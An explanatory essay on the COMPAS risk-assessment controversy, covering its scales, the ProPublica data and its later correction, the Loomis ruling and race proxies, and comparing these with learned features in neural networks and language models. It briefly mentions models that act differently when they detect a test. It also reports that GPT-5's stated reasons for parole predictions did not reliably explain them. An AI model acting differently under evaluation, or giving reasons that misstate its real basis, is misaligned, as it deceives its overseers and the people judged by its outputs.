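# How the recidivism algorithm debate anticipated and diverged from later AI alignment concerns

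## Risk scores, alignment and the order of events

A risk assessment tool uses a questionnaire and a formula to turn facts about a person into a score for how likely they are to reoffend or miss a court date. American courts, jails and parole boards have relied on such tools for decades. In 2016, a dispute about race and fairness in a commercial tool called COMPAS became the first large public argument over whether an algorithm does what society wants. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, now ask much the same question about systems that write text and software and act on a user's behalf.

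Recidivism means reoffending. Researchers cannot observe crimes that nobody reports or solves, so they usually count new arrests or charges within a set period instead.

### From interview to decision

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) came from Northpointe, a company since renamed equivant. Staff first enter a person's criminal record into the software, then interview the person or give them a self-report form. According to Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers for prospective customers, an assessment takes between ten minutes and an hour, depending on how much the agency wants to know. People may lie, so the questionnaire includes some bizarre and improbable items to catch defensive answers, and the software flags the 5 to 10 percent of respondents whose answers look most suspect.

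Developers build the formula from records of people whose later conduct they know. They measure how each feature of a person relates to the outcome and combine the features into one number. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, civil society groups and research laboratories, counts this as a basic form of AI, though usually a much simpler one than a deep neural network. The inputs are hand-specified factors, such as age or number of prior arrests, which somebody chose and named before the formula existed. The target is what developers build the formula to predict. When nobody can measure the target directly, developers use a measurable proxy, such as arrest for crime.

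The raw number means little alone, so the software converts it into a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 within a norm group (a reference sample of offenders that the agency selects). Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) compares the method to car insurance. Someone who scores 4 looks less risky than 60 percent of the norm group and riskier than 30 percent, so an 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of a new crime. The choice of norm group also matters, because the same raw number can fall in one decile against jail inmates and in another against people on probation. Northpointe offered eight norm groups in 2012, divided by sex and setting.

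The official sees a bar chart. In the reports that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin described in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), three bars show pretrial, general and violent risk, and a separate needs assessment covers areas such as employment, housing and substance abuse. The bars are based on a comparison with a group of people who have similar histories, and the court noted that they do not give the likelihood that a particular person will reoffend.

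After COMPAS produces a score, a person makes the decision. Northpointe presented COMPAS as decision support, allowed staff to override the risk level, and expected them to do so in 8 to 15 percent of cases. Agencies could also change the cut-off for high risk. A rural county might treat a violence score of 7 as high, while a large city might set the cut-off at 8 or 9. That flexibility is sensible, but it means the "high risk" label looks like a measurement even though it depends partly on a policy choice about how much risk to tolerate.

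Agencies use these scores at nearly every stage of a criminal case. equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) covers one part of a software suite with modules for pretrial services, jail, probation, prison and parole. Before trial, a score can inform the bail decision, which is whether to release a defendant and on what bond. Probation offices use scores to sort their caseloads, parole boards consult them about early release, and prisons use them to classify inmates. The First Step Act of 2018 ordered the US Attorney General to develop a risk and needs system for managing the federal prison population. Scores were used in sentencing later than in probation and parole, and the Wisconsin court thought they suited it less well because a sentence has several purposes and only some of them concern reoffending. Judges in nine states were nonetheless receiving risk assessments at sentencing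 by the time Angwin, Larson and colleagues published *Machine Bias* (2016).

### Learned systems and the meaning of alignment

Developers build a language model without a questionnaire. They train a neural network on huge amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the text well, and the network forms learned features, which are patterns that nobody chose or named. Further training, often with rewards for answers that people or automatic checks approve, shapes how the model responds. An agent is such a model with access to tools, so it can search files, run code or send messages over many steps without a person approving each one. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote that systems that only make recommendations have relatively little potential for harm, while systems with direct control over the world can do harm that people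 cannot necessarily correct or oversee. Their example of a recommending system was speech software. A recommendation to keep someone in jail is more serious, but a judge can still disregard a COMPAS chart. AI systems also have abilities that a points formula lacks. In 2025 an AI agent placed in the top 5 percent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

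Definitions of alignment vary, and not all of them are compatible. A common one requires an AI system's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intend. But scientists still know little about what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. For that reason, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), much current research deals with behaviour alone and takes alignment to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". What a person intends can also be understood in different ways. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between following a person's direct orders, acting on the wishes behind them, and serving the preferences that the person's conduct reveals.

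The behavioural definition suits a risk score better than the fuller one. A risk score has no goals of its own, so whether it is "aligned" depends on what it does and whose intentions count. In the case of COMPAS, several parties' intentions could count. Northpointe designed the tool to help corrections departments place, manage and treat offenders. A county might want to use it to decide whom to release before trial, and a prosecutor could cite a high score as a reason against probation. The same formula could serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

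### From parole tables to language models

Statistical prediction entered criminal justice long before computers did. In the mid-1920s Illinois held more than seven thousand prisoners, and its parole officials spent two or three minutes with each man whose case they reached, as Harcourt (2003) recounts in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois institutions, and in 1928 he proposed a more systematic method that scored each man on 21 factors, including his type of offence, work record and psychiatric prognosis. A man received one point for every factor on which he fell on the favourable side of the average, so anyone could check his total by hand. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5 percent violated parole, compared with 76 percent of those with 2 to 4 points. Burgess calculated these rates on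 the same men whose records he had used to derive the factors, which probably made the method look more accurate than it was.

Illinois began using parole prediction in practice in 1933, as Lejins (1962) records in *Parole Prediction*. Such tools became common elsewhere mainly in the 1970s and 1980s. *History of Risk Assessment*, from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, divides the development of risk assessment into four generations. Unaided professional judgement came first, followed by tables like Burgess's that relied on fixed facts. The third generation added factors that can change, such as needs that treatment might address, and the fourth tied the score to how a case is managed over time. Northpointe first developed COMPAS in 1998 and marketed it as a fourth-generation tool.

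The use of risk assessments in sentencing turned a technical practice into a political issue. In *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers*, a speech given in Philadelphia, Holder (2014), then US Attorney General, said parole boards had used risk assessments successfully for years. He objected to using them to set punishment because factors such as education, socioeconomic background or neighbourhood might worsen disparities that were already too common, and he asked the US Sentencing Commission to study the matter. The commission did not launch a study, but ProPublica, the non-profit newsroom where Angwin and colleagues worked, conducted its own.

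Much of what followed happened between May and October 2016. On 23 May ProPublica published "Machine Bias", which opened with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, 18, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. Vernon Prater, 41, who had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS rated Borden 8 and Prater 3. Two years later Prater was in prison for a new theft and Borden had no new charges. The article's main evidence was statistical, since two cases cannot discredit a formula that estimates probabilities. Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS erred in different directions for Black and white defendants.

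In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a research programme on accidents in machine learning and mentioned fairness as separate work that they supported. On 13 July, the Wisconsin court decided the Loomis case, allowing judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing within limits. In September, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues released *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), which gave the first proof that attractive measures of fairness can conflict. Chouldechova (2017) proved a related result for groups with different rates of reoffending in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, first released in October 2016.

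The Partnership on AI published its report on risk tools in 2019, after most of the experts it consulted had judged them unready to support detention without an individual hearing. Language models reached the general public later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and agents followed within a few years. Risk tools remained in use after these newer systems arrived. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes AI decision support as prevalent in the criminal justice system.

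### The Broward County data

Much of the evidence in the COMPAS dispute comes from one Florida county. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still ranks COMPAS as the most extensively studied case in algorithmic fairness, and researchers have mostly studied it using files that ProPublica assembled and released.

The reporters chose Broward County because it is large, used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They discarded assessments from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed at the pretrial stage, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They then matched names and dates of birth to the county's criminal records up to 1 April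 2016. Misspelt names and wrong dates caused some matching errors. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent had errors.

ProPublica used Northpointe's benchmark for recidivism, which was a new misdemeanor or felony within two years of the assessment. In the data, this meant a new arrest or charge for a crime that came after the one that led to the scoring. The reporters excluded traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing a court hearing, and charges filed after the assessment for earlier conduct.

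COMPAS labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica merged medium and high into one "higher risk" category, on the ground that Northpointe's guide described both as drawing more interest from supervision agencies than a low score. Its two-year file holds 7,214 people:

| | Low risk (1 to 4) | Higher risk (5 to 10) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No new arrest or charge | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
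| New arrest or charge | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |

Four quantities in the later argument come from such a table. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 3,251 of 7,214, or 45.1 percent. The false positive rate is the share labelled higher risk among people who did not reoffend, here 1,282 of 3,963, or 32.3 percent. The false negative rate is the share labelled low risk among people who did reoffend, here 1,216 of 3,251, or 37.4 percent. Positive predictive value is the share who reoffended among people labelled higher risk, here 2,035 of 3,317, or 61 percent.

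Researchers used ProPublica's data file for three years before anyone pointed out a flaw in it. The economist Matias Barenstein (2019) described the flaw in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, where he plotted the people in the file by the date of their assessment. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped people assessed after that date if they did not reoffend but kept them if they did, which left 998 reoffenders in the file who should have been excluded. Removing them lowers the base rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

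Correcting the error does not change the false positive rate, because that rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. Barenstein found that the false negative rate and overall accuracy barely change either. Positive predictive value changes substantially because it depends on how many reoffenders the sample contains. ProPublica's central comparison of error rates therefore still holds, but its figure of 61 percent for how often a higher-risk label proved right is too high.

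## Factors chosen by hand and features learned from data

The Broward County files contain COMPAS scores but few of the answers used to calculate them. The best sources on the inputs are Northpointe's manuals for customers, which name each scale and list its questions.

### Inside the COMPAS formula

The general and violent COMPAS scores each combine a person's age with several scales, which are smaller scores that each add up the answers on one subject. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the questions. For the criminal involvement scale, staff record how often the person has been arrested, jailed for 30 days or more, sent to prison and put on probation. The noncompliance scale mostly counts violations of probation and parole. Eight of the nine questions on history of violence count past arrests of a particular kind, such as family violence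 or weapons offences, and the ninth covers discipline for fighting or threatening people in custody. The drug questions cover treatment, drinking or drug use at the time of arrest, and hard drug use in youth.

The vocational and educational scale is the longest of the five and has the least to do with crime. Five of its twelve questions concern school: whether the person finished, the last grade completed, usual marks, any suspension or expulsion, and any repeated years. The other seven concern work. Staff ask whether the person has a job, has a trade, can verify an employer or school, and worked or studied for most of the past year. They also ask whether the person wants more training, would expect to succeed in a good job, and finds it harder than other people to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage.

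Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, matched the scales to the scores:

| Scale | Questions | General score | Violence score |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 | yes | |
| Substance abuse | 10 at most | yes | |
| Vocational and educational | 12 | yes | yes |
| History of violence | 9 | | yes |
| History of noncompliance | 5 | | yes |

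Northpointe published the form of the violence score in its guide for practitioners:

violence score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocational and educational × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

Each w is a separate weight that Northpointe set according to how strongly that item was associated with new offences against people in its study data. The minus signs mean that the score is lower for people who are older or who were older when first arrested. The company did not publish the weights. After Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the score and concluded that it treated age in a more complicated way, the company called the equation an informal description.

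Even without the weights, the equation explains some surprising results. Northpointe describes a 51-year-old man with five arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offences, which put him in the top decile for history of violence. But he was first arrested at 33 and has never broken the terms of supervision, so his violence risk score is in decile 3. If he were 25 and had been first arrested at 16, the same five arrests would put him in decile 8, which counts as high risk. Conversely, someone who has never been arrested for violence can score medium or high if they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age, and have a history of failed supervision.

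Northpointe defends including factors such as unemployment in its violence scale by arguing that a scale made up almost entirely of past violence would predict poorly. It leaves out the current offence because its research found that a current violent charge did not help to predict later violence in general. A judge might well find both choices odd, but can at least see that unemployment raises the prediction of violence and ask whether it should.

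### 137 questions or six inputs

Critics often described COMPAS as a formula with 137 inputs. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was based on 137 variables. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a 2022 paper, still gives 137 questions as the input, including ones about parents who went to prison and friends who take drugs. equivant, the company behind COMPAS, had objected to this description early in 2018, when a *Science Advances* article reported that a two-factor model matched COMPAS's accuracy. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company called the figure of 137 "highly misleading". It said that most of the questions measure needs such as housing or treatment, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only".

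The questionnaire does have 137 items, but the company was counting inputs. Its six inputs are mostly scales, so one input can contain twelve questions. According to the table, each score draws on at most 26 questions, and the two together draw on at most 40, because both use the questions about work and school. About 97 questions, or seven in ten, therefore affect neither reoffending score. These cover loneliness, boredom, crime in the neighbourhood and arrests in the family, and some are statements to agree or disagree with, such as "A hungry person has a right to steal."

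equivant is therefore right on the main point, although its own documents helped to cause the confusion. In the 2009 manual, Northpointe described the general score as involving criminal associates, but the items listed underneath include no question about friends. The description of the violence score mentions a current arrest for assault, which the practitioners' guide excludes. Even the count of six is doubtful. The company's 2016 list for the general score has seven entries: criminal involvement, drug problems, age at assessment, age at first adjudication (the first time a court ruled on a charge), number of prior arrests, arrest rate, and the vocational and educational scale.

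In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the critics Rudin, Wang and Coker accepted that the violence score uses up to 26 of the 137 items, but they raised a different objection. They asked why an agency should collect something as private as whether a person's mother was ever arrested if models with far fewer factors predict about as well. Their earlier objection, that long questionnaires invite typing errors, loses some force once it is clear how few items are used, since a mistake in a question about loneliness cannot change a risk score, but the privacy objection applies to all 137 items.

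### The Public Safety Assessment

Other developers chose a much shorter list. The philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free tool for decisions about release before trial. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, as do many counties elsewhere. It has nine factors, which are set out in APPR's *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that supports courts using the tool. Different factors count toward different outcomes:

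| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | yes | only if 20 or younger and charged with violence |
| Current violent offence | | | yes |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | yes | yes | yes |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | any conviction counts | yes | any conviction counts |
| Prior felony conviction | any conviction counts | yes | any conviction counts |
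| Prior violent conviction | | yes | yes |
| Missed court in past two years | yes | yes | |
| Missed court more than two years ago | yes | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | yes | |

Each factor carries a published number of points. Software adds up the points and converts the totals for missed court and new arrest into scores from 1 to 6. The total for violence becomes a yes-or-no flag. APPR (2022) requires courts to report the three results separately and to show each person's result on all nine factors. It also forbids staff to calculate scores by hand, because people make arithmetic mistakes. A defence lawyer with the tables could still check a score.

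The PSA and COMPAS both treat youth as a sign of risk, but they differ on almost everything else. The PSA has no questions about work, school, drugs or friends. It relies mainly on convictions, while COMPAS counts many arrests that may never have led to a conviction. The PSA also uses a current violent charge to predict violence, though Northpointe found that factor useless. The two teams studied different people and different outcomes, so both findings could be correct. Still, a county choosing between the tools can see the disagreement and ask each developer to justify its choice.

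The factors in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) were only partly chosen by hand. According to Stanford Law School (2019), its researchers had hundreds of factors available and kept the nine that predicted best across jurisdictions, so much of the selection was statistical. People still decided which facts to record, named every candidate factor, and could veto one that predicted well. The data is harder to check than the scoring points. The Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) puts the number of cases behind the tool at 1.5 million, while APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* puts it at about 750,000, both from roughly 300 jurisdictions.

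### Disputing a named factor

People can object to a named factor, and sometimes they get it excluded. Northpointe noted in its guide that New York did not allow pretrial tools to use age, gender or marital status. Northpointe calls age one of the best predictors of violent reoffending, so a tool without it will probably sort people less accurately. New York's officials could decide that the rule was worth the loss of accuracy because they knew which factor they were excluding.

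Holder's objection in 2014 was of this kind, since education and socioeconomic background are close to what the vocational and educational scale measures. Some lawyers go further and argue that the US Constitution already excludes certain factors. Karp (2023) contends that the First Amendment bars courts from considering a defendant's abstract beliefs at sentencing unless those beliefs have some connection to the offence, and that factors in general risk tools lack that connection. This argument clearly applies to the statement about a hungry person's right to steal. The statement does not enter the COMPAS risk scores, but it contributes to a needs scale, and a judge may see the needs results on the same report. Karp argues that officials should explain a defendant's needs in words, without quantifying them.

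Objections like these usually come after a tool has been designed. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin found that developers of risk tools make judgments about equality, accuracy and the purpose of punishment without law to guide them. Publishing the list of factors allows a legislature to correct these judgments later, but does not ensure that anyone with public authority made them in the first place.

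In principle, a developer can remove a factor simply by deleting it, recalculating the weights of the remaining factors, and measuring how much accuracy falls. The remaining factors often recover part of the loss because they overlap with the deleted one. In Northpointe's figures from 6,485 assessments in California prisons, the vocational and educational scale had a correlation of −0.22 with age at first arrest and 0.11 with prior arrests, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. People with more trouble at school and work tended to have been arrested younger, but the tendency was weak. If Northpointe deleted the scale's twelve questions, the two arrest factors would recover only a little of the lost information.

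### Racial information without a question about race

Race is not among the published inputs to COMPAS or the PSA. Leaving it out ensures that two people with identical answers get the same score whatever their race, but scores can still differ between racial groups because the groups' answers differ.

Suppose that 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B are unemployed, and that a formula adds five points for unemployment. Group A then averages two points from this question and group B averages one, even though the formula doesn't use group membership. In the United States, unemployment and unfinished schooling are more common among Black people than among white people, partly because of past and present discrimination. Twelve questions about work and school can therefore raise the average score of Black defendants without any question about race. Rudin and colleagues single out the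 question about finding work above the minimum wage as a direct proxy for socioeconomic status.

The effect of asking about employment depends on whether unemployment predicts reoffending in both groups. If it does, the question improves the forecast but also passes on an existing inequality, and removing it makes the forecast worse. If unemployment predicts reoffending in only one group, the question makes the score less accurate as well as less equal. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, writes of "the impossibility of race neutrality" in risk assessment and separates tests of equal inputs from tests of equal outputs. Dropping race satisfies only the first. The same difficulty arises with neighbourhood data, which some tools use. Jabri cites a 2017 review that raised the question of whether more accurate prediction from such data might widen gaps by race, gender or class, and that identified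 no study of how accurate the neighbourhood data was.

Outsiders have not been able to measure how much the job and school questions in COMPAS affect its scores. Rudin and colleagues combined ProPublica's file with county probation records and could work out the answers to 15 of the 40 questions behind the two scores, but none of the 12 about work and school. The general case against those questions is strong, but nobody can tell from the Broward data how many points they added to Black defendants' scores.

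In the same example, whether a person has a job is also a weak clue to their group. If the groups are the same size, two-thirds of the people without a job belong to group A. Suppose there are three such clues, each twice as common in A as in B and unrelated to the others within each group. Someone who shows all three is eight times as likely to come from A as from B, a probability of 89 percent. An image or a page of text contains thousands of such clues, far more than a formula with a handful of inputs can combine.

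### Race in medical images

Radiologists cannot easily tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested whether neural networks could. Using three collections of chest X-rays from more than 240,000 patients in total, they trained standard image networks to predict each patient's self-reported race from the pixels alone.

The researchers measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen Black patient above a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and at least 0.96 on patients from the other collections. For comparison, equivant treats an AUC of 0.70 as the accepted standard for a good tool that predicts reoffending. Results for other kinds of image were lower, at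 0.91 for X-rays of the hand, 0.82 for single mammograms, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for chest CT scans from outside hospitals.

The researchers then looked for a simple explanation that would have settled the matter for a risk score. They tested whether the networks were picking up body weight, or diseases that are more common in one group. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55 in one collection, and the patients' recorded diseases reached no more than 0.61. Breast density and age together also reached 0.61 on the mammograms. The networks still scored 0.94 or better on chest X-rays after the researchers removed information about bone density. They could also predict race from blurred, cropped or degraded images, and did not depend on any one part of the body.

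Those networks had been trained to find race, which no hospital would ask for, but another experiment was closer to ordinary use. The team trained a network only to detect disease in chest X-rays, removed its last layer, and froze the rest so its learned features could not change. They then trained a new last layer to predict race from those features and got an AUC of 0.86. A network trained to recognise the same patient in different images gave 0.83. In both cases, features learned for another purpose carried a good deal of information about race.

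The new layer shows that information about race was available in the first network. But a network can carry information that has little effect on its answers, so the first network may not have used race to diagnose disease. Banerjee and colleagues are careful not to claim that it did. They worry that a network that did misuse race would be hard to catch, because the radiologist checking it cannot see race in the image and usually has no record of it. The hospital could compare error rates between racial groups only if it had collected the patients' race.

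A legislature that objected to COMPAS's questions about jobs and school could ban them by name, and Northpointe could delete them. If a rule barred X-ray software from using race, developers would have no such question to delete. They could retrain the network, alter the images or penalise unequal errors, but they would then have to test whether the change had worked. Banerjee and colleagues expect information about race to be hard to remove because it is spread so widely through the image.

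### Language models asked about rearrest

Large language models have brought learned features back to the prediction of reoffending. They can read a case file in ordinary English, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter. Early results suggest that the models can predict rearrest, although their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) provides the clearest example of that dependence. One of its datasets covers 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC in 2002 and 2003, and records whether each was arrested again within four years. When the team gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, the facts about each defendant and asked whether that person would reoffend, it answered no for all 1,003.

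They then changed the question, describing two defendants at a time and asking which was more likely to reoffend. They used the number of times the language model picked each person as a rough risk score. Comparing every defendant with every other would have taken over a million questions, so they sorted the defendants into groups of about 100 for whom a conventional statistical model made similar predictions, and compared only people in the same group. Because the language model slightly favoured whichever defendant came first, they asked about each pair in both orders, for a total of almost 100,000 questions. This took about 26 hours and cost $6. The researchers judged that models can draw on general knowledge to make informative predictions in data of this kind. The first attempt alone would have made the model look useless, although its training had given it some ability to rank the same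 people.

Models can also lean towards harsher ratings. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a 2025 pilot study, human experts and language models rated invented offenders using the HCR-20, a structured guide to judging the risk of violence. The models consistently gave higher overall scores than the experts. Because the offenders were invented, there were no outcomes to show whose scores were more accurate. Still, the result makes it hard to describe language models as simply lenient or harsh.

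Hannah Laqueur of the University of California, Davis, and Ryan Copus, a law professor at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, made the most direct comparison with a traditional tool in *Computational Clinical Judgment* (2026). They gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to assess the risk of rearrest. They compared the results with those of a machine learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables, more than twice the number of questions behind the two COMPAS scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than that model, although nobody had trained it specifically on arrest outcomes.

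The result is striking, but the sample has only 113 hearings, so a few cases could change the size of the gap. The two methods also used different evidence. The transcripts could include a person's account of the crime, plans for release and answers to the board's questions, much of which never reaches an administrative database. GPT-5's advantage may have come from better information, better use of it, or both. The distinction may hardly matter to a parole board, because a traditional formula cannot use a transcript at all.

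When a model reads the whole transcript, the parole board also loses the control that a list of factors provided. A person's way of speaking can carry signs of schooling, region, class and race, and the board cannot delete it as it could delete a question about high school. The board could ask the model for its reasons, which a points formula cannot give. Laqueur and Copus tested this too, and found that GPT-5's stated justifications did not reliably explain its predictions. A prisoner could therefore rebut every reason the model gave without addressing the features that produced the score.

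## Trade secrets and opaque networks

COMPAS gave no reasons for its predictions because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, whereas GPT-5 gave reasons that did not explain its predictions. Northpointe could have shown how it calculated any defendant's score but chose not to. The developers of a large neural network can publish every number in it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. A court can order a company to disclose a formula, but that remedy doesn't work when the developers have no explanation to disclose.

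### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea deal let the judge consider them at sentencing.

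The judge received a background report with a COMPAS chart that rated Loomis high risk on all three bars. The report warned that the scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor cited them as sentencing factors anyway. The judge then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision, and the risk assessment tools. The judge imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

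Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued mainly from due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. In 1977 the US Supreme Court had overturned a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defence had not seen, and a Wisconsin appeals court later applied the same principle to lesser penalties. Loomis argued that the secret formula put him in the same position, because he could see his scores but could not check how the software had calculated them.

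The Wisconsin Supreme Court called the comparison imperfect. Loomis and the judge had the same COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests. He could correct wrong answers and argue that other facts made the scores unreliable.

The court's answer deals with errors in the inputs but not in the formula. If COMPAS gave too much weight to 12 arrests, confirming the number did not help Loomis. Even a wrong input can be hard to challenge when the weights are secret. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who found a mistake on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score.

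Secrecy also left the court unsure how COMPAS used sex. Loomis objected to the software taking his sex into account and said it counted as a risk factor. The State said that the software scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with a norm group of their own sex. The court did not settle which description was right, but ruled that using sex made the scores more accurate and so did not violate due process.

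### Conditions on the use of COMPAS

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but restricted what they could do with it. A judge may not use a risk score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score can help a judge assess whether a person could live safely under supervision in the community, but it cannot settle the question, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every background report with a COMPAS assessment must also carry a written notice of these limits and of five cautions:

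- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
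- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The court expected the list of cautions to change as evidence came in, and said that a Wisconsin study, for example, could replace the fourth. A new study cannot remove the caution about secrecy. Judges who read that caution learn that they lack information, but not what the information is.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence, concluding that the trial judge had given the COMPAS scores little or no weight. The judge had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the tool. The court may be right, but the judge had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation, and nobody can test his later claim.

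The decision was unanimous, although two justices wrote separately, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson was more troubled by how little the court knew about the tool, since the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so it did not rule on whether a secret formula violates due process.

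### Reconstructing the effect of age

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the secret formula from the Broward County data, using the raw scores rather than the deciles. Their main difficulty was that they had none of the answers about work, school or drugs. If younger defendants were also more often unemployed, an ordinary statistical model would attribute part of the effect of unemployment to age.

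Rudin and colleagues got around this by looking only at the lowest scores. In Northpointe's published formula, only the two age terms can lower a score. The lowest score at any given age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier record, whose current arrest was their first and whose other answers were all as favourable as possible. That person's score would depend only on age. The researchers plotted everyone's raw score against age and traced the lower edge of the points, using 100 people with no known record for the general score and 92 for the violence score.

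If the formula simply multiplied age by a fixed weight, as Northpointe's guide indicated, the lower edge would be a straight line. Instead it fell steeply among young people and flattened out later. Rudin and colleagues approximated it with straight segments:

| Score | Age range | Change in raw score per year |
|---|---|---:|
| General | up to 33.27 | −0.056 |
| General | 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 |
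| General | 49.82 and over | −0.021 |
| Violence | up to 21.77 | −0.205 |
| Violence | 21.77 to 34.51 | −0.070 |
| Violence | 34.51 to 47.91 | −0.040 |
| Violence | 47.91 and over | −0.026 |

On these figures, ageing from 20 to 30 lowers the raw general score by 0.56 (10 × 0.056), while ageing from 55 to 65 lowers it by only 0.21 (10 × 0.021). The difference is larger for violence, where a year of age counts nearly eight times as much for a teenager as for someone over 48.

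Rudin and colleagues cannot confirm that COMPAS works this way. Their method assumes that the formula adds up separate terms, and that for most ages the data includes at least one person with the most favourable answer to every question. They could check the second assumption for criminal records but not for work, school or drugs. If no 60-year-old in the data had favourable answers on all of those, the lowest score at 60 would be too high, and the line would bend even if the real formula were linear in age. Northpointe could have resolved this by publishing one line of its code. It eventually replied that the guide did not go into transformations of the variables, which suggests that the bend is real.

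### ProPublica's regression on race

The shape of the age curve matters because of a claim ProPublica made about race. Besides comparing error rates, its reporters ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. Northpointe objected that the model was badly specified. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the model and replied that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar characteristics.

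The weak point is how the regression controlled for age. ProPublica sorted people into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), and the regression treated everyone within a band as the same age. In the Broward data, the median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, both in the middle band. On Rudin and colleagues' fitted line, a 27-year-old's raw score is 0.34 higher than a 33-year-old's if nothing else differs. Because the regression does not adjust for this six-year difference, the effect of that difference may appear in its estimate for race.

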